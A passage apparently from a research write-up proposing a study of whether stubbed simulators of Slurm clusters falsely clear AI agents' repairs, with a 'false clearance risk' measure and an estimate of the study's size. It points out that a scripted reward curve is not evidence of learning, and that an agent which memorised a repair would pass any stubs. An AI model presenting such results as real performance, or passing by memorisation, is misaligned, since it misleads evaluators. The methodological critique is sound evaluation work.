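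The to-do list *what I need you to do* (huggingmenfordays, 2026) still lists a reward curve from real training as required before submission. The project does include a curve that rises from 0.03 to 0.51 over 24 steps, but the program that generates it replays scripted actions that improve on a schedule. The curve shows that the grader gives better actions a higher reward, not that a model learned anything.

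Zhan and colleagues' work is a good model for the missing study. They define the *false clearance risk* as

$$\text{FCR}=\Pr(\text{fails in reality}\mid\text{passes in simulation})$$

A simulator and a real system can often disagree on individual trials even when their average scores match, because simulated successes that fail in reality can offset real successes that fail in simulation. In one set of experiments, the simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, while a camera recorded 42 brief failures. A second simulator always agreed with the first, so comparing two sets of stubs would not replace testing against a live system.

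A study of Slurm incidents could work as follows:

1. **Build matching versions.** Evaluators choose faults that can exist in both environments and use the same task descriptions, file paths and limits. The live version runs real Slurm daemons in a microVM, with a separate network namespace for each node.
2. **Fix the rules in advance.** They write the live grader and decide on the analysis before any agent runs. The live grader submits a job and checks that it finishes on the repaired node.
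3. **Run the same agents in both.** Each agent attempts every incident several times in each version, in random order. This gives the gap $G$ for each agent and incident.
4. **Replay successful repairs.** They run the commands from each stubbed success on the live cluster, which gives an estimate of false clearance. Replaying live successes on the stubs shows how often the stubs reject a good repair.

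The third step tests a particular repair, and the fourth tests whether the agent can adapt. If evaluators replayed the reference repair for `hpc_outage` on a real cluster, it would fail because it never resumes the drained node. An agent working on the live cluster could see that the node was still drained and run the missing command.

The study also needs a version in which the agent gets no useful output, to check whether the agent uses the output at all. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compares medical agents that receive real or simulated laboratory results. One agent diagnosed 20.7% of cases correctly with real results, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none. It was hardly using the results, so its similar scores with real and simulated ones don't show that the simulation was good enough. A Slurm agent that had memorised the four correct lines would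 likewise do equally well with any stubs, however poor.

Besides comparing pass rates, the study should check whether both environments rank the agents in the same order, because many evaluators mainly want to know which version of an agent is better. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares rankings of customer-service agents in simulated and real conversations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a corresponding set-up for training, in which the same agent learns either from a model that imitates a terminal or from a real terminal.

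The study need not be very large. Six incidents, three agents and 20 attempts in each version would give 360 live episodes. At five minutes each, set-up would take 30 hours of machine time, and snapshots could reduce that considerably. If 60 stubbed successes all worked on the live cluster, the false clearance risk would probably be below 5%, assuming independent results. Repeated attempts at one incident are not fully independent, so adding incidents would help more than adding attempts.

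The study could use a fixed random seed to introduce the same faults at the same times, as *SRE-Marathon* does, but live runs would still vary because the faults' effects depend on traffic and on the agent's actions. Evaluators should therefore also compare two sets of live runs with each other. If these differ as much as the stubbed and live runs do, the stubs may not be the cause of the difference.
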